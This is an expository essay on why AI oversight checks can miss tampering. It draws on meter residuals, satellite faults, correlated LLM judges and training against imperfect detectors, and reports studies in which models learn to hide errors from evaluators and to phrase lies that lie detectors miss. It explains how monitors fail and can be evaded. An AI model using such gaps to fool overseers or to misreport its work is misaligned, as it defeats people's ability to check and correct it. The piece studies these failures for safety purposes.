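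On the day of the purchase, all seven meters read 500. The new rows of $H$ are copies of the old ones, so a move that left the old readings unchanged also leaves the new ones unchanged. The overseer now has a more precise value for $g + b$ but knows no more about $g$ than before.

*STAR-GRPO* has a similar theorem about language models in training. Each answer gets several scores, which the paper calls "views" of the reward. If an attack leaves the differences between all pairs of views unchanged, for example by adding the same amount to every score, no method that uses only those differences can detect it. As a remedy, the paper compares the ordinary score with an additional score for a standard version of the answer, but it states that this weakens only attacks that make the two scores differ.

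### A meter on the intake

The overseer could instead put a fourth meter on the second connection, where the bought electricity comes in. This meter reads only $b$, so its row in $H$ is $(0, 1)$. On the day of the purchase, the four readings would be 500, 500, 500 and 400.

These readings do not contradict each other, because the state $(100, 400)$ fits all four exactly and the residual is still zero. The intake meter reveals the purchase by reading 400 when it should read 0. Subtracting the intake from the output shows that the plant generated 100. The gap has closed because the overseer can now calculate the outcome from the readings, but a detector that checks only for disagreement would still find none.

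Whether the intake reading produces a residual depends on which states the check allows. If its model of the plant has no purchases, $x$ contains only $g$, the intake meter should always read 0, and a reading of 400 produces a residual. This is a legitimate way to build a check, but it works only because somebody thought of the second connection, put a meter there and decided what it should read. With only the output meters, the narrower model finds nothing on the day of the purchase, since readings of 500, 500 and 500 fit a plant that generated 500.

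The intake meter also introduces a weakness. Suppose the AI buys 400 megawatt-hours and hacks that one meter to read 0. The readings are then 500, 500, 500 and 0, exactly as if the AI had generated all 500 megawatt-hours itself. The alteration $(0, 0, 0, -400)$ equals $Hd$ with $d = (400, -400)$, so altering one meter is now as undetectable as a coordinated attack. The three output meters can't reveal the false reading because none of them measures intake separately. Power-grid engineers call such a meter critical, meaning that without it they couldn't work out the state of the system, and that no residual can show whether it is faulty.

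The number of meters is therefore a poor guide to how safe they are. With $k$ measurements and $n$ unknowns, someone who controls more than $k - n$ of the measurements can always construct a fault that does not show in the residual. For this plant, $k - n$ is 2, so controlling three meters is always enough, but an attacker needs only one. Uwineza and Farrell give a similar example with five measurements and four unknowns. Two of the measurements respond to the state in the same way, so they can check each other. A fault in any one of the other three has no effect on the residual.

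They also show that protection can weaken gradually before it fails completely. In an example with six satellites, they calculate the ratio of the squared horizontal position error to the squared residual for the worst possible fault. The ratio is about 4.6 when one measurement is faulty and 46 when two are. With three it is infinite, so the receiver could report the wrong position with no sign of trouble. In another example, going from six satellites to twenty cuts the worst ratio for a single fault from about 30 to 0.1. Extra satellites can do this because each one is in a different direction and so responds differently to a change in position, unlike a seventh meter on the same output line.

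The plant's remedy is a second meter on the intake. If the AI hacks only one, the two read 400 and 0. Each differs from their average by 200, so the overseer knows one is wrong but not which, and would need a third meter to settle it by majority. Anything newly measured needs redundant meters of its own, however many the plant already has elsewhere.

### A composite number that passes every test

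In his post for ARC, Paul Christiano offers an example from number theory that needs no meters or random errors. The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a large number $n$ is prime. It picks a number $a$, called the base, and calculates the remainder when $a^n$ is divided by $n$. If $n$ is prime, the remainder is always the same as that of $a$, which mathematicians write as

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n.$$

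Any other remainder proves that $n$ is composite.

One base may not be enough to expose a composite number. The number 91, which is 7 × 13, passes with base 3 but fails with base 2, where the remainder is 37 instead of 2. Trying more bases works well for most composite numbers. *Lecture Notes on Primality Testing* (2007) proves that each random base has at least a one-half chance of exposing such a number, so twenty random bases would all miss it less than once in a million attempts.

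The proof excludes a rare group of composites called Carmichael numbers, of which only 255 are below 100 million. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes with every base because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all divide 560. If $p$ is one of the three factors and doesn't divide $a$, Fermat's little theorem gives $a^{p-1} \equiv 1 \pmod p$. Since 560 is a multiple of $p - 1$, $a^{560} \equiv 1 \pmod p$ and so $a^{561} \equiv a \pmod p$. If $p$ does divide $a$, both sides are 0 modulo $p$. The congruence holds modulo 3, 11 and 17, and therefore modulo their product.

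Trying more bases on 561 is like adding more output meters at the plant. The results are all correct and all agree, because 561 has the property that the test checks for, even though it isn't prime.

The version in the lecture notes also checks whether the base shares a factor with $n$, and 240 of the 560 possible bases share one with 561. But this is a different test, and it rarely helps when all the prime factors are large.

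The Miller–Rabin test handles these numbers by looking at more of the calculation. To test 561, it divides 560 by 2 until the result is odd, which gives 35. It then calculates $a^{35}$ and squares the result repeatedly, keeping only remainders, until it reaches $a^{560}$. With base 2, the sequence is

$$263,\ 166,\ 67,\ 1,\ 1.$$

The Fermat test would use only the final 1, which is what a prime would give. But the 67 before the first 1 shows that 561 is composite. Its square is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so $67^2 \equiv 1 \pmod{561}$. If $n$ were prime, only 1 and −1 could have a square of 1, because $y^2 \equiv 1$ means $n$ divides $(y-1)(y+1)$, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Here the product is 66 × 68, and 561 divides neither number. It shares the factor 33 with 66 and the factor 17 with 68, so the test also factors 561 as 33 × 17.

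Extra bases become useful again under this test. *The Miller-Rabin primality test*, another set of lecture notes, states that for any given composite number, at most a quarter of the bases fail to expose it. Ideally, a second kind of meter would likewise close the gap and make repetition worthwhile. However, Christiano warns that someone who had found only the Fermat test might have no automatic way to get from it to a better one, and nobody has shown that a better test exists for every pair of mechanisms.

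The comparison with the plant fails in one respect. The results of the Fermat test don't distinguish 561 from a prime, but anyone who runs the test has the number itself and can show that it is composite by dividing it by 3.

### Detectors that receive more than readings

Many proposed detectors, including those that Roger and colleagues tested, similarly receive a description of the case as well as the readings. If the AI at the plant bought 400 megawatt-hours, its log probably contains the orders, which the log of an honest day doesn't. The inputs then differ, so the proof doesn't apply. This makes detection possible, but not guaranteed. In the function correctness dataset, the techniques did no better than simple baselines even though the faulty code was in the input.

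The proof works again if the larger input is also the same in both worlds, with $m$ replaced by everything the detector receives. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies this to training in which a program called a verifier marks a model's answers and the marks serve as rewards. A monitor has access to the questions, the answers, the marks and every update to the model. The paper compares a world where every answer the verifier accepts is correct with one where some accepted answers are wrong. Training depends only on the marks, so it runs identically in both worlds and leaves identical records. A monitor that follows a fixed rule therefore gives the same verdict in both worlds and must be wrong in one of them.

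The theorem assumes that nothing available to the monitor, including the answers themselves, rules out either world, so the monitor cannot determine whether the answers are right. This assumption fails for arithmetic, because the monitor could redo the sum. It is more plausible for a long piece of research that nobody knows how to assess, or for a request that people could reasonably interpret in two ways. A detector's prior information about the subject therefore matters as much as the amount of data it receives.

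*The Agent Knew* (2026) extends the argument to activations. It considers two worlds that have the same task, tools and random seed but differ in one fact, which determines whether an action is a violation. Until the agent encounters that fact, everything it has read and written is the same in both worlds. Its activations depend only on that text and on the model's weights, so they are the same too. Any monitor that reads them has an AUROC of 0.5 up to that point. Where the agent did have the fact, a monitor based on Gemma-4 that checked that model's own actions reached 0.96.

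At the plant, it therefore matters who arranges the purchase. If the AI places the orders, it knows the electricity was bought, and a probe might find that knowledge. But suppose the AI pays a contractor to run the generators, and the contractor secretly buys the electricity instead. The AI sees an invoice for 500 megawatt-hours and output meters that read 500, just as it would if the contractor were honest. Even a perfect reading of its activations wouldn't reveal the purchase, because the AI doesn't know about it. *The Agent Knew* concludes that a safeguard then needs a second channel that fetches the missing fact before the agent acts. Here that could mean checking the contractor's fuel deliveries before paying the invoice.

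## How often separate measurements fail together

Overseers who install several sensors usually hope that the sensors' errors will be independent. If three yes-or-no sensors are each wrong 10% of the time, and an error in one has no connection with errors in the others, all three are wrong together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. With ten such sensors, the figure would be one in ten billion.

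Now suppose that a single cause makes every sensor wrong in 2% of cases, and that in the rest each sensor errs by itself 8% of the time. Each sensor still errs in about 10% of cases overall, so testing them one at a time would show almost no change. But all three are now wrong together with probability

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.08^3 \approx 0.0205,$$

which is about twenty times as often. Ten sensors do no better, because the 2% remains however many there are. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, a single cause that makes several measurements wrong at once and in the same way. Buying electricity has this effect on the power plant's output meters. On every day it happens, all of them mislead the overseer about generation.

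In this example, unanimity becomes less reliable as the overseer adds sensors. When all the sensors agree, they are wrong 2.6% of the time if there are three and 4.5% of the time if there are ten. Ten sensors are less likely than three to all avoid individual errors, so correct agreement becomes rarer, while the common cause still makes every sensor agree whenever it occurs. The frequency of the common cause therefore matters most, and estimates of it exist for only a few kinds of measurement.

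### Satellites that are all wrong in the same way

Satellite navigation has one of the best-studied examples of separate measurements failing together. A receiver works out its position from its distances to several satellites and the positions those satellites broadcast. The operators of a constellation, such as the American GPS or the Russian GLONASS, calculate the satellites' positions in a frame of reference that does not turn with the Earth. To convert them into positions relative to the ground, the operators need the Earth orientation parameters, which are current values for the direction of the Earth's axis and small variations in the Earth's rotation.

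If the values are wrong, every satellite in the constellation may broadcast a position that is rotated about the Earth's centre by the same small angle. Rotation doesn't change distances. The measured distances therefore fit a receiver that has moved around the Earth by that angle just as well as they would otherwise have fitted the true position. The receiver reports the wrong place, and no satellite contradicts any other. Lee (2013), in *New Advanced RAIM with Improved Availability for Detecting Constellation-wide Faults*, derives the same result from the linear model: the fault has the form $Hd$, so the residual stays the same however large the position error is. (RAIM, or receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, is the engineers' name for a receiver's consistency check.)

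An error of this type occurred on 17 June 2012, but on only one satellite. The FAA's *PRN 19 Ephemeris Update Anomaly on 17 June 2012* (2012), a report by the US aviation regulator, describes how the GPS satellite broadcast wrong data about its position for 26.5 minutes while its signal still marked it as healthy. FAA engineers ran measurements from a station in Newfoundland through two versions of the consistency check. The newer version excluded the satellite throughout, and the horizontal error never exceeded 3.1 metres. The older version, which allows for larger random errors, readmitted the satellite for the last seven minutes, and the error reached 35.5 metres.

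The FAA report does not give the cause, but the ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *Milestone 2 Report* (2015), by a joint US and European working group, identifies it as an Earth orientation fault. The check caught the fault because the other satellites had correct data. If all of them had received the same wrong values, they would have agreed and the check would have missed it.

GLONASS came much closer to that situation on 1 April 2014, when all its satellites began to broadcast wrong positions. Beutler, Dach and colleagues, in *GLONASS in April, What Went Wrong*, found errors of up to 200 kilometres in each coordinate, lasting up to ten hours on some satellites. When they fitted orbits to the wrong positions alone, the fit was as good as for correct ones, to within about half a metre. But these orbits were rotated by about half a degree from the true ones.

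*How GLONASS Failed for 11 Hours and Multi-GNSS Survived* (van Diggelen, 2014) shows a GLONASS receiver in Harwich, England, reporting a position about 50 kilometres from its true location. None of the satellites' signals carried a warning. According to Javad Ashjaee, the president of a receiver manufacturer, one engineer had uploaded the wrong software.

The working group lists the event only as a possible Earth orientation fault, and the rotation was not quite uniform. Differences of about 71 metres remained after Beutler and colleagues corrected for it, so a strict check within GLONASS might have detected a problem. In practice, receivers that used both systems detected it because the GLONASS data conflicted with the GPS data. Some discarded the GLONASS data and kept working, but in a network of about 60 receivers in and around Switzerland, about 40% stopped tracking both constellations.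 Receivers that also used BeiDou, the Chinese constellation, could identify which of the two was wrong.

### What the engineers added

Lee's remedy is to combine the distances from two constellations in one calculation, assuming that at most one constellation has a consistent fault. If GPS is wrong and Galileo, the European system, is right, no single position fits both sets of distances, so the calculation leaves a residual.

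A fault with a known form also allows a more specific test. In *Analysis of ARAIM Against EOP GPS-Galileo Faults on LPV-200 Precision Approach* (2014), Perea Diaz, Joerger and colleagues designed a check for two constellations that relies on Earth orientation errors only being able to rotate the satellites' positions. The working group also suggests comparing newly broadcast positions with earlier, validated ones. This could reveal the error even if it affected every satellite in a constellation, because the new positions would disagree with the earlier ones.

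These methods still need an estimate of how likely a whole constellation is to fail, because a receiver uses it to calculate how far wrong its position could be. Walter, Blanch and colleagues (2019), in *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM*, estimate the hourly rate from the number of faults $k$ in $T$ hours of operation as

$$\hat{R} = \frac{k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{T}.$$

The extra half fault prevents a record without faults from giving a rate of zero. Multiplying the rate by the average duration of a fault gives the probability that one is in progress at any moment. GPS had no known constellation-wide fault in 11 years, which gives a rate of about 5 faults per million hours. Walter and colleagues advise adding one imaginary fault to the count for safety and using a probability of 1 in 10,000 when the system guides an aircraft's descent. GLONASS had two constellation-wide faults in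 nine years, each lasting about ten hours, which gives a probability of about 3 in 10,000.

For horizontal navigation, the draft international standards used in *Efficient Monitoring of Constellation Clock Offset Faults in Advanced RAIM* (Blanch and Walter, 2026) set default fault probabilities of 1 in 100 million for GPS and 2 in 10,000 for Galileo. The GPS figure can't come from counting faults, because by the 2019 formula it would take about 5,700 years without a fault to support a rate that low. Walter and colleagues describe a justification for horizontal navigation that rests on precedent rather than measurement, which may be sensible policy. Regulators have certified receivers for over 20 years on the assumption that such faults never happen.

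Because of the Galileo figure, a receiver has to guard against any conceivable fault across all Galileo satellites, which it does by comparing its position with one from GPS alone. If the GPS satellites are badly placed, the possible error becomes too large for the receiver to be useful. Blanch and Walter therefore consider a narrower fault, in which a new clock setting reaches only some of the satellites. With 14 satellites in view, these could be split into two groups in 8,191 ways, and their method covers all of them with one calculation. In one example, the standard deviation that the test has to allow for in the north–south direction fell from 32 metres to 5.9 metres. The gain depends on clock faults being the main way a whole constellation fails, since the narrower test doesn't cover arbitrary faults.

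A second constellation also helps only if it doesn't share the first one's errors. Walter and colleagues argue that wrong Earth orientation values are the only plausible common cause across constellations, and that the risk is negligible. Each operator gets its values from a separate organisation, and an error of more than a metre would be noticeable because the Earth's movements are slow and well recorded. The wrong data would also reach the satellites gradually, so updated satellites would at first disagree with the rest. But once every satellite had the data, an aircraft could no longer detect the error. The argument is strong for satellites because people have measured the Earth's rotation for decades and know how fast it can change, but the overseer of an AI system would rarely have anything comparable.

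### Programs written separately

Software engineers have tried to create independence through N-version programming. Several people each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. The method relies on the programmers making mistakes independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption directly.

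Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs for a missile-defence problem. Each program had to read radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each got a different set, so that a common set would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

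Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the task's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from different universities had faults in common. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming shared several faults with others.

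Despite this result, a vote among all 27 programs would never have failed, because at least 19 of them were right on every test. Few projects could afford 27 versions, though, and with three versions, two that make the same mistake outvote the third. The count of 1,255 also includes tests on which programs gave different wrong answers, which a comparison would have exposed. Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other applications. Some proponents of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it.

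The experiment could not detect mistakes common to all 28 programs. Knight and Leveson thought such a mistake very unlikely and pointed out that it would only have strengthened their conclusion. But a blind spot shared by all measurements is this kind of failure. An error in the specification would be another, since all 27 programmers worked from the same one. That specification had been used in an earlier experiment and carefully revised, so it had received more scrutiny than most.

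Cost used to limit this approach, because ten versions cost about ten times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. How independent those versions are depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to judge work that people have no time to check, and often combine several models in a panel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes, using more than 350 models in total. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second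 dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Part of the agreement probably comes from the questions. But Kim and colleagues also found more agreement between models from the same company or with the same basic architecture, which the questions alone wouldn't explain. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies made them. Kim and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different measure of similarity.

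A model acting as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as a judge and compared its marks with the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often most for models from its own company.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their majority answer counted as correct. Kohli converted the average correlation between two judges' errors, $\bar{\phi}$, into an effective number of independent judges:

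$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges. If the errors have no correlation, $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $k$, and if they coincide completely, it is 1. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. However many judges with that correlation joined the panel, the total would never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, barely above the best single judge's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer, and on the other 22 they were split between the two wrong answers. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from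 independent judges.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and counted minority interpretations as mistakes. Kohli did adjust for some items being harder for everyone, but this explained only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 14% with a finer division of the items. That adjustment wouldn't account for errors from a reading that models favour and most people don't. But such a reading would still be a common cause of error if the overseer wants the answer that most people would give.

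The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Better models make fewer mistakes, but there is little sign that their remaining mistakes are more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper kind of automatic judge. The two kinds made correlated errors, even with each vendor's more expensive version. Possible reasons include similar training, unwritten conventions and an overly literal reading of the instructions, but the data could not separate these explanations.

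### Why agreement does not reveal the dependence

All of these studies had correct answers to compare with. Overseers often use judges because they have no such answers, so it would be useful to estimate the judges' accuracy from the judges' answers alone. Dawid and Skene published a standard method for this in 1979. It starts with provisional answers, for example from a majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rate against them. It then revises the provisional answers, giving more weight to judges that seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The method assumes that, given the true answer, one judge's error doesn't make another's more likely.

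A simpler calculation for yes-or-no questions shows what happens when that assumption is false. Suppose that each judge errs equally often in both directions. Let $p_i$ be the accuracy of judge $i$, and let $c_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Two independent judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $a_{ij}$ is $p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$, which rearranges to

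$$2a_{ij} - 1 = c_i c_j.$$

With three judges there are three pairs, and the three equations are enough to find every judge's accuracy without a single correct answer:

$$c_1^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

The table applies this to three judges who each err 8% of the time on their own. A common cause also makes all three wrong in some further share of cases.

| Cases where all are wrong from a common cause | Agreement between two judges | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
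|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.3% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| 2% | 85.6% | 92.2% | 90.2% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% | 73.6% |

As the common cause becomes more frequent, the judges' true accuracy falls but their estimated accuracy rises, because the calculation attributes all agreement beyond chance to accuracy, including agreement that comes from shared errors. The method of Dawid and Skene has the same weakness. If every judge gives the same wrong answer, the provisional answer is also wrong, and every judge appears to be right. A judge who sees the truth and dissents appears to be wrong and loses weight.

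In a larger panel, two judges that agree with each other much more than with the rest probably have something in common. An excess of unanimous answers also suggests that the judges are not independent in the way the method assumes, but unanimity is common on easy questions too. If the true answer were reversed in every case in the last row of the table where the common cause operates, each shared error would become a shared success without any judge changing an answer. The answers alone therefore can't show whether the judges are all right or all wrong in those cases. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out every evaluation of a group of judges that is logically consistent with their answers, and these include evaluations with correlated errors as well as ones with independent errors.

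Better ways of combining votes have helped little. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method and a vote weighted by accuracy, but they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. Kohli also cites a method that models correlations between judges and reduces errors by up to 25%, but it can't recover the right answer when every judge is wrong in the same way.

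Measuring the common cause therefore requires knowing the truth about some cases. Overseers naturally investigate disagreements first, but an error shared by every measurement never causes one, so they would also have to check a random sample of unanimous answers. With the three sensors and the 2% common cause, about 115 such checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one shared error. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend calibrating each judge against correct answers, separately for every model it judges. At the power plant, the overseer could randomly pick days when all the meters agree and compare the fuel burned with the electricity supposedly generated.

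## How selection and training favour outcomes in the gap

If developers discard the results that set off a detector and train an AI system on the rest, the system can come to exploit a shared blind spot more often because the detector misses results that exploit it, whereas satellite faults don't become more frequent when receivers fail to notice them. An estimate of how often the system exploits the blind spot may therefore be far too low if it was made before training.

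### Filtering 1,000 apparent successes

Suppose the AI's score at the power plant depends on one official meter, and this meter reads 500 on 1,000 days. On 700 of those days, the plant generated the electricity. On 200, the AI hacked the official meter but missed some of the others. On the remaining 100, the AI bought the electricity, and every meter worked. The overseer runs a consistency check that catches 90% of the hacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of the days when the meters agree. The overseer then discards every day with an alarm.

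| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Honest generation | 700 | 665 |
| Partial hack | 200 | 20 |
| Purchase | 100 | 95 |
| Fakes as a share of all days | 30% | 15% |
| Purchases as a share of fakes | 33% | 83% |

The check flags purchases only by false alarm, as it does honest days. It is still worth having because it halves the share of fakes, but improving it further would achieve little. If it caught every hack, it would remove only 20 more days, and one day in eight would still be a purchase.

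Filtering alone doesn't make purchases more common relative to honest days. However strict the check is, there are seven honest days for every purchase both before and after it. The ratio starts to change when developers reward whatever passes the check.

### Rewarding what passes

Suppose training makes the AI use each method as often as that method appears among the survivors, and that the developers repeat this for several rounds. In each round, a method's share grows or shrinks according to how often it produces a reading of 500 that passes the check. Let $a$ be the fraction of attempts at honest generation that reach 500, and $b$ the fraction of attempted purchases that do. False alarms affect both equally and cancel out. After $n$ further rounds, the ratio of purchases to honest attempts is

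$$\frac{1}{7}\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^n.$$

Generators break down, so let $a$ be 0.7. Electricity is nearly always for sale, so let $b$ be 0.98. The ratio then grows by a factor of 1.4 each round, and after ten rounds the AI buys electricity about four times as often as it generates it. The hacks have almost disappeared by then, so the overseer sees fewer alarms than at the start.

If the two numbers were swapped, so that honest generation was the more reliable method, ten rounds would leave about one purchase for every 200 honest attempts. Training therefore favours the gap only where exploiting it is easier than doing the work. The AI must also try a method that exploits the gap, since an untried method has a share of zero, which stays at zero however often it is multiplied. This is a simplification. In real training, rewarding one method can make similar ones more likely, including some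 that the AI has not yet tried.

Roger and colleagues think that discarding a fixed percentage of the most suspicious cases could plausibly be enough to avoid measurement tampering in practice. That seems right for the hacks in this example, but it would do nothing about the purchases.

### Evaluators who see only part of the world

The same pressure arises when the measurement is a person's opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of an AI's attempts at a task, and developers use those choices to infer what to reward in training. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens if those people see only part of what the AI did.

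In the paper's main example, an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips. The evaluator sees only a log. If the CUDA installation fails, the log shows an error message, unless the assistant has added an instruction to discard such messages. The log then doesn't mention CUDA, just as if the assistant had never tried to install it. When the evaluator sees a log like this, it believes with probability $p_{\text{hide}}$ that a failure was hidden. If $p_{\text{hide}}$ is low enough, the evaluator rates this log above one that shows an error, and training teaches the assistant to hide its errors. This is closer to a gap than to tampering, because the log still records whatever the commands send to it.

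To generalise the example, let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and let $B(s \mid o)$ be the probability that the evaluator assigns to $s$ after seeing $o$. The evaluator's estimate of the value is the average of $G$ under those beliefs, which Lang and colleagues write as $(B \cdot G)(o)$. The evaluator prefers $o$ to $o'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[(B \cdot G)(o) - (B \cdot G)(o')]\big),$$

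where $\sigma$ again squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how reliably the evaluator picks the option that looks better. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. It therefore rewards how good events look.

Theorem 4.5 in the paper describes the result. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Write $J$ for the average true value of a policy, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average apparent value, $E^+$ for the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates it, and $E^-$ for the average underestimate. By definition,

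$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

If the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that looks best without being best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than one that is best without looking best, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. This means that its $E^+$ is higher, its $E^-$ is lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call a rise in $E^+$ "deceptive inflation", because the policy gains approval by making itself look better than it is. Buying electricity is an example. They call a fall in $E^-$ at the expense of true value "overjustification", and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan next week's.

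Their second installation example shows that scepticism alone does not solve the problem, because it can lead to overjustification. The assistant installs NumPy, a Python library, and the log normally shows no output if the installation succeeds. A very sceptical evaluator takes the lack of output to mean that the assistant skipped the installation, so the assistant learns to produce a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read.

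An evaluator who knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly would cause neither problem, because their estimates would be right on average. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic and instead ask what would happen if the developers knew the evaluator's beliefs $B$ and corrected for them.

According to Theorem 5.2, even unlimited feedback may not be enough. The evaluator's choices depend on $G$ only through $B \cdot G$. The kernel of $B$, written $\ker B$, contains every change to $G$ that leaves all of the evaluator's estimates as they were. Not every such change is possible, because $G$ has to be a sum of rewards for the individual states that the world passes through. The functions of that form make up the image of a matrix $\Gamma$, written $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$. Feedback therefore determines $G$ only up to a constant, which is harmless, and any element of

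$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

which may not be. Lang and colleagues call this set the ambiguity. In the linear model of the plant's meters, some changes in the world left every reading the same. Here, some changes in what the evaluator wants leave every choice the same.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Feedback reveals only a weighted average of the values of these two cases, so it can't rule out that the evaluator places enormous value on suppressed errors. An AI trained on that interpretation would hide its errors even though the developers had modelled the evaluator correctly. In the NumPy example, feedback determines $G$ up to a constant, because the only change to $G$ that would leave the feedback the same is one that no sum of rewards for individual states could produce.

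Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator, using two settings of the evaluator's beliefs for each. Standard RLHF learned a wrong action in all four tests. A version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account learned the right action in both NumPy tests and one CUDA test, but still hid errors in the other CUDA test. They attribute the CUDA success to luck, since some ambiguity remained. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

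These examples are tiny, but nobody can write down a real person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators approved of a simulated hand that was only hovering between the camera and the ball. If developers know that the evaluators believed they saw a grasp, they can attribute the approval to grasping. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. At the plant, an overseer who always assumes that no electricity was bought would not have such varied beliefs, so the feedback would contain no information about how bad a purchase would be.

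Lang and Forré suggest using a large pretrained model to supply features broad enough to include the evaluator's own, but the proposal is theoretical and untested. A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's preferences depend on what they believe the AI can do. *RLHS* (2025) takes a simpler approach and collects feedback after the evaluator has experienced the consequences. This helps if the evaluator eventually learns the missing fact, for instance when the electricity sellers bill the plant.

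### Fewer examples for the detector

Training also affects the data that detectors learn from. Redwood's most successful probe needs cases in which the measurements disagree. Roger and colleagues anticipate that an AI trained to avoid such disagreement might produce plenty of honest successes and complete fakes, but very few of these cases.

They propose two ways to replace the missing examples. People could write cases of partial tampering themselves, which should be easier than faking every measurement, or developers could train a copy of the AI with a weaker penalty for inconsistent measurements, preferably in an environment where tampering does little harm. The benchmark tested neither, because its datasets are fixed and no AI was trying to get past the detectors. Both proposals would also produce only examples of tampering, since the meters agree even when a purchase goes wrong.

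### Training against an imperfect detector

Later experiments did apply this pressure. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They trained a lie detector on a language model's activations for 5% of the questions and used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie the detector caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2. They then trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on these preferences.

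The result depended on how many lies the detector caught. With GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each question and training reinforces the better ones, a detector that caught more than about 90% of lies generally led to honest models. When it caught fewer than about 70%, the trained models lied in over 85% of their answers.

These models had learned which lies the detector would miss, as the average rewards show. If the detector catches a fraction $t$ of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns $2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$ on average, which is more than the 1 it would earn for honesty only if $t$ is below a third. At a detection rate of 70%, indiscriminate lying earns less than honesty. The models found wordings that the detector missed, and with little to hold them close to their original behaviour, some began every answer with the same cautious phrase.

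A strong penalty for drifting from the original model kept models honest even with a weaker detector. So did DPO, a method that trains the model on a fixed set of answer pairs instead of answers it generates itself. With DPO, the models lied in under 25% of answers at realistic detection rates. Both results fit the idea that training can favour answers in a gap only after the model has produced some. Cundy and Gleave warn that larger models may need fewer examples to learn how to evade a detector, and that developers are using weaker and weaker drift penalties.

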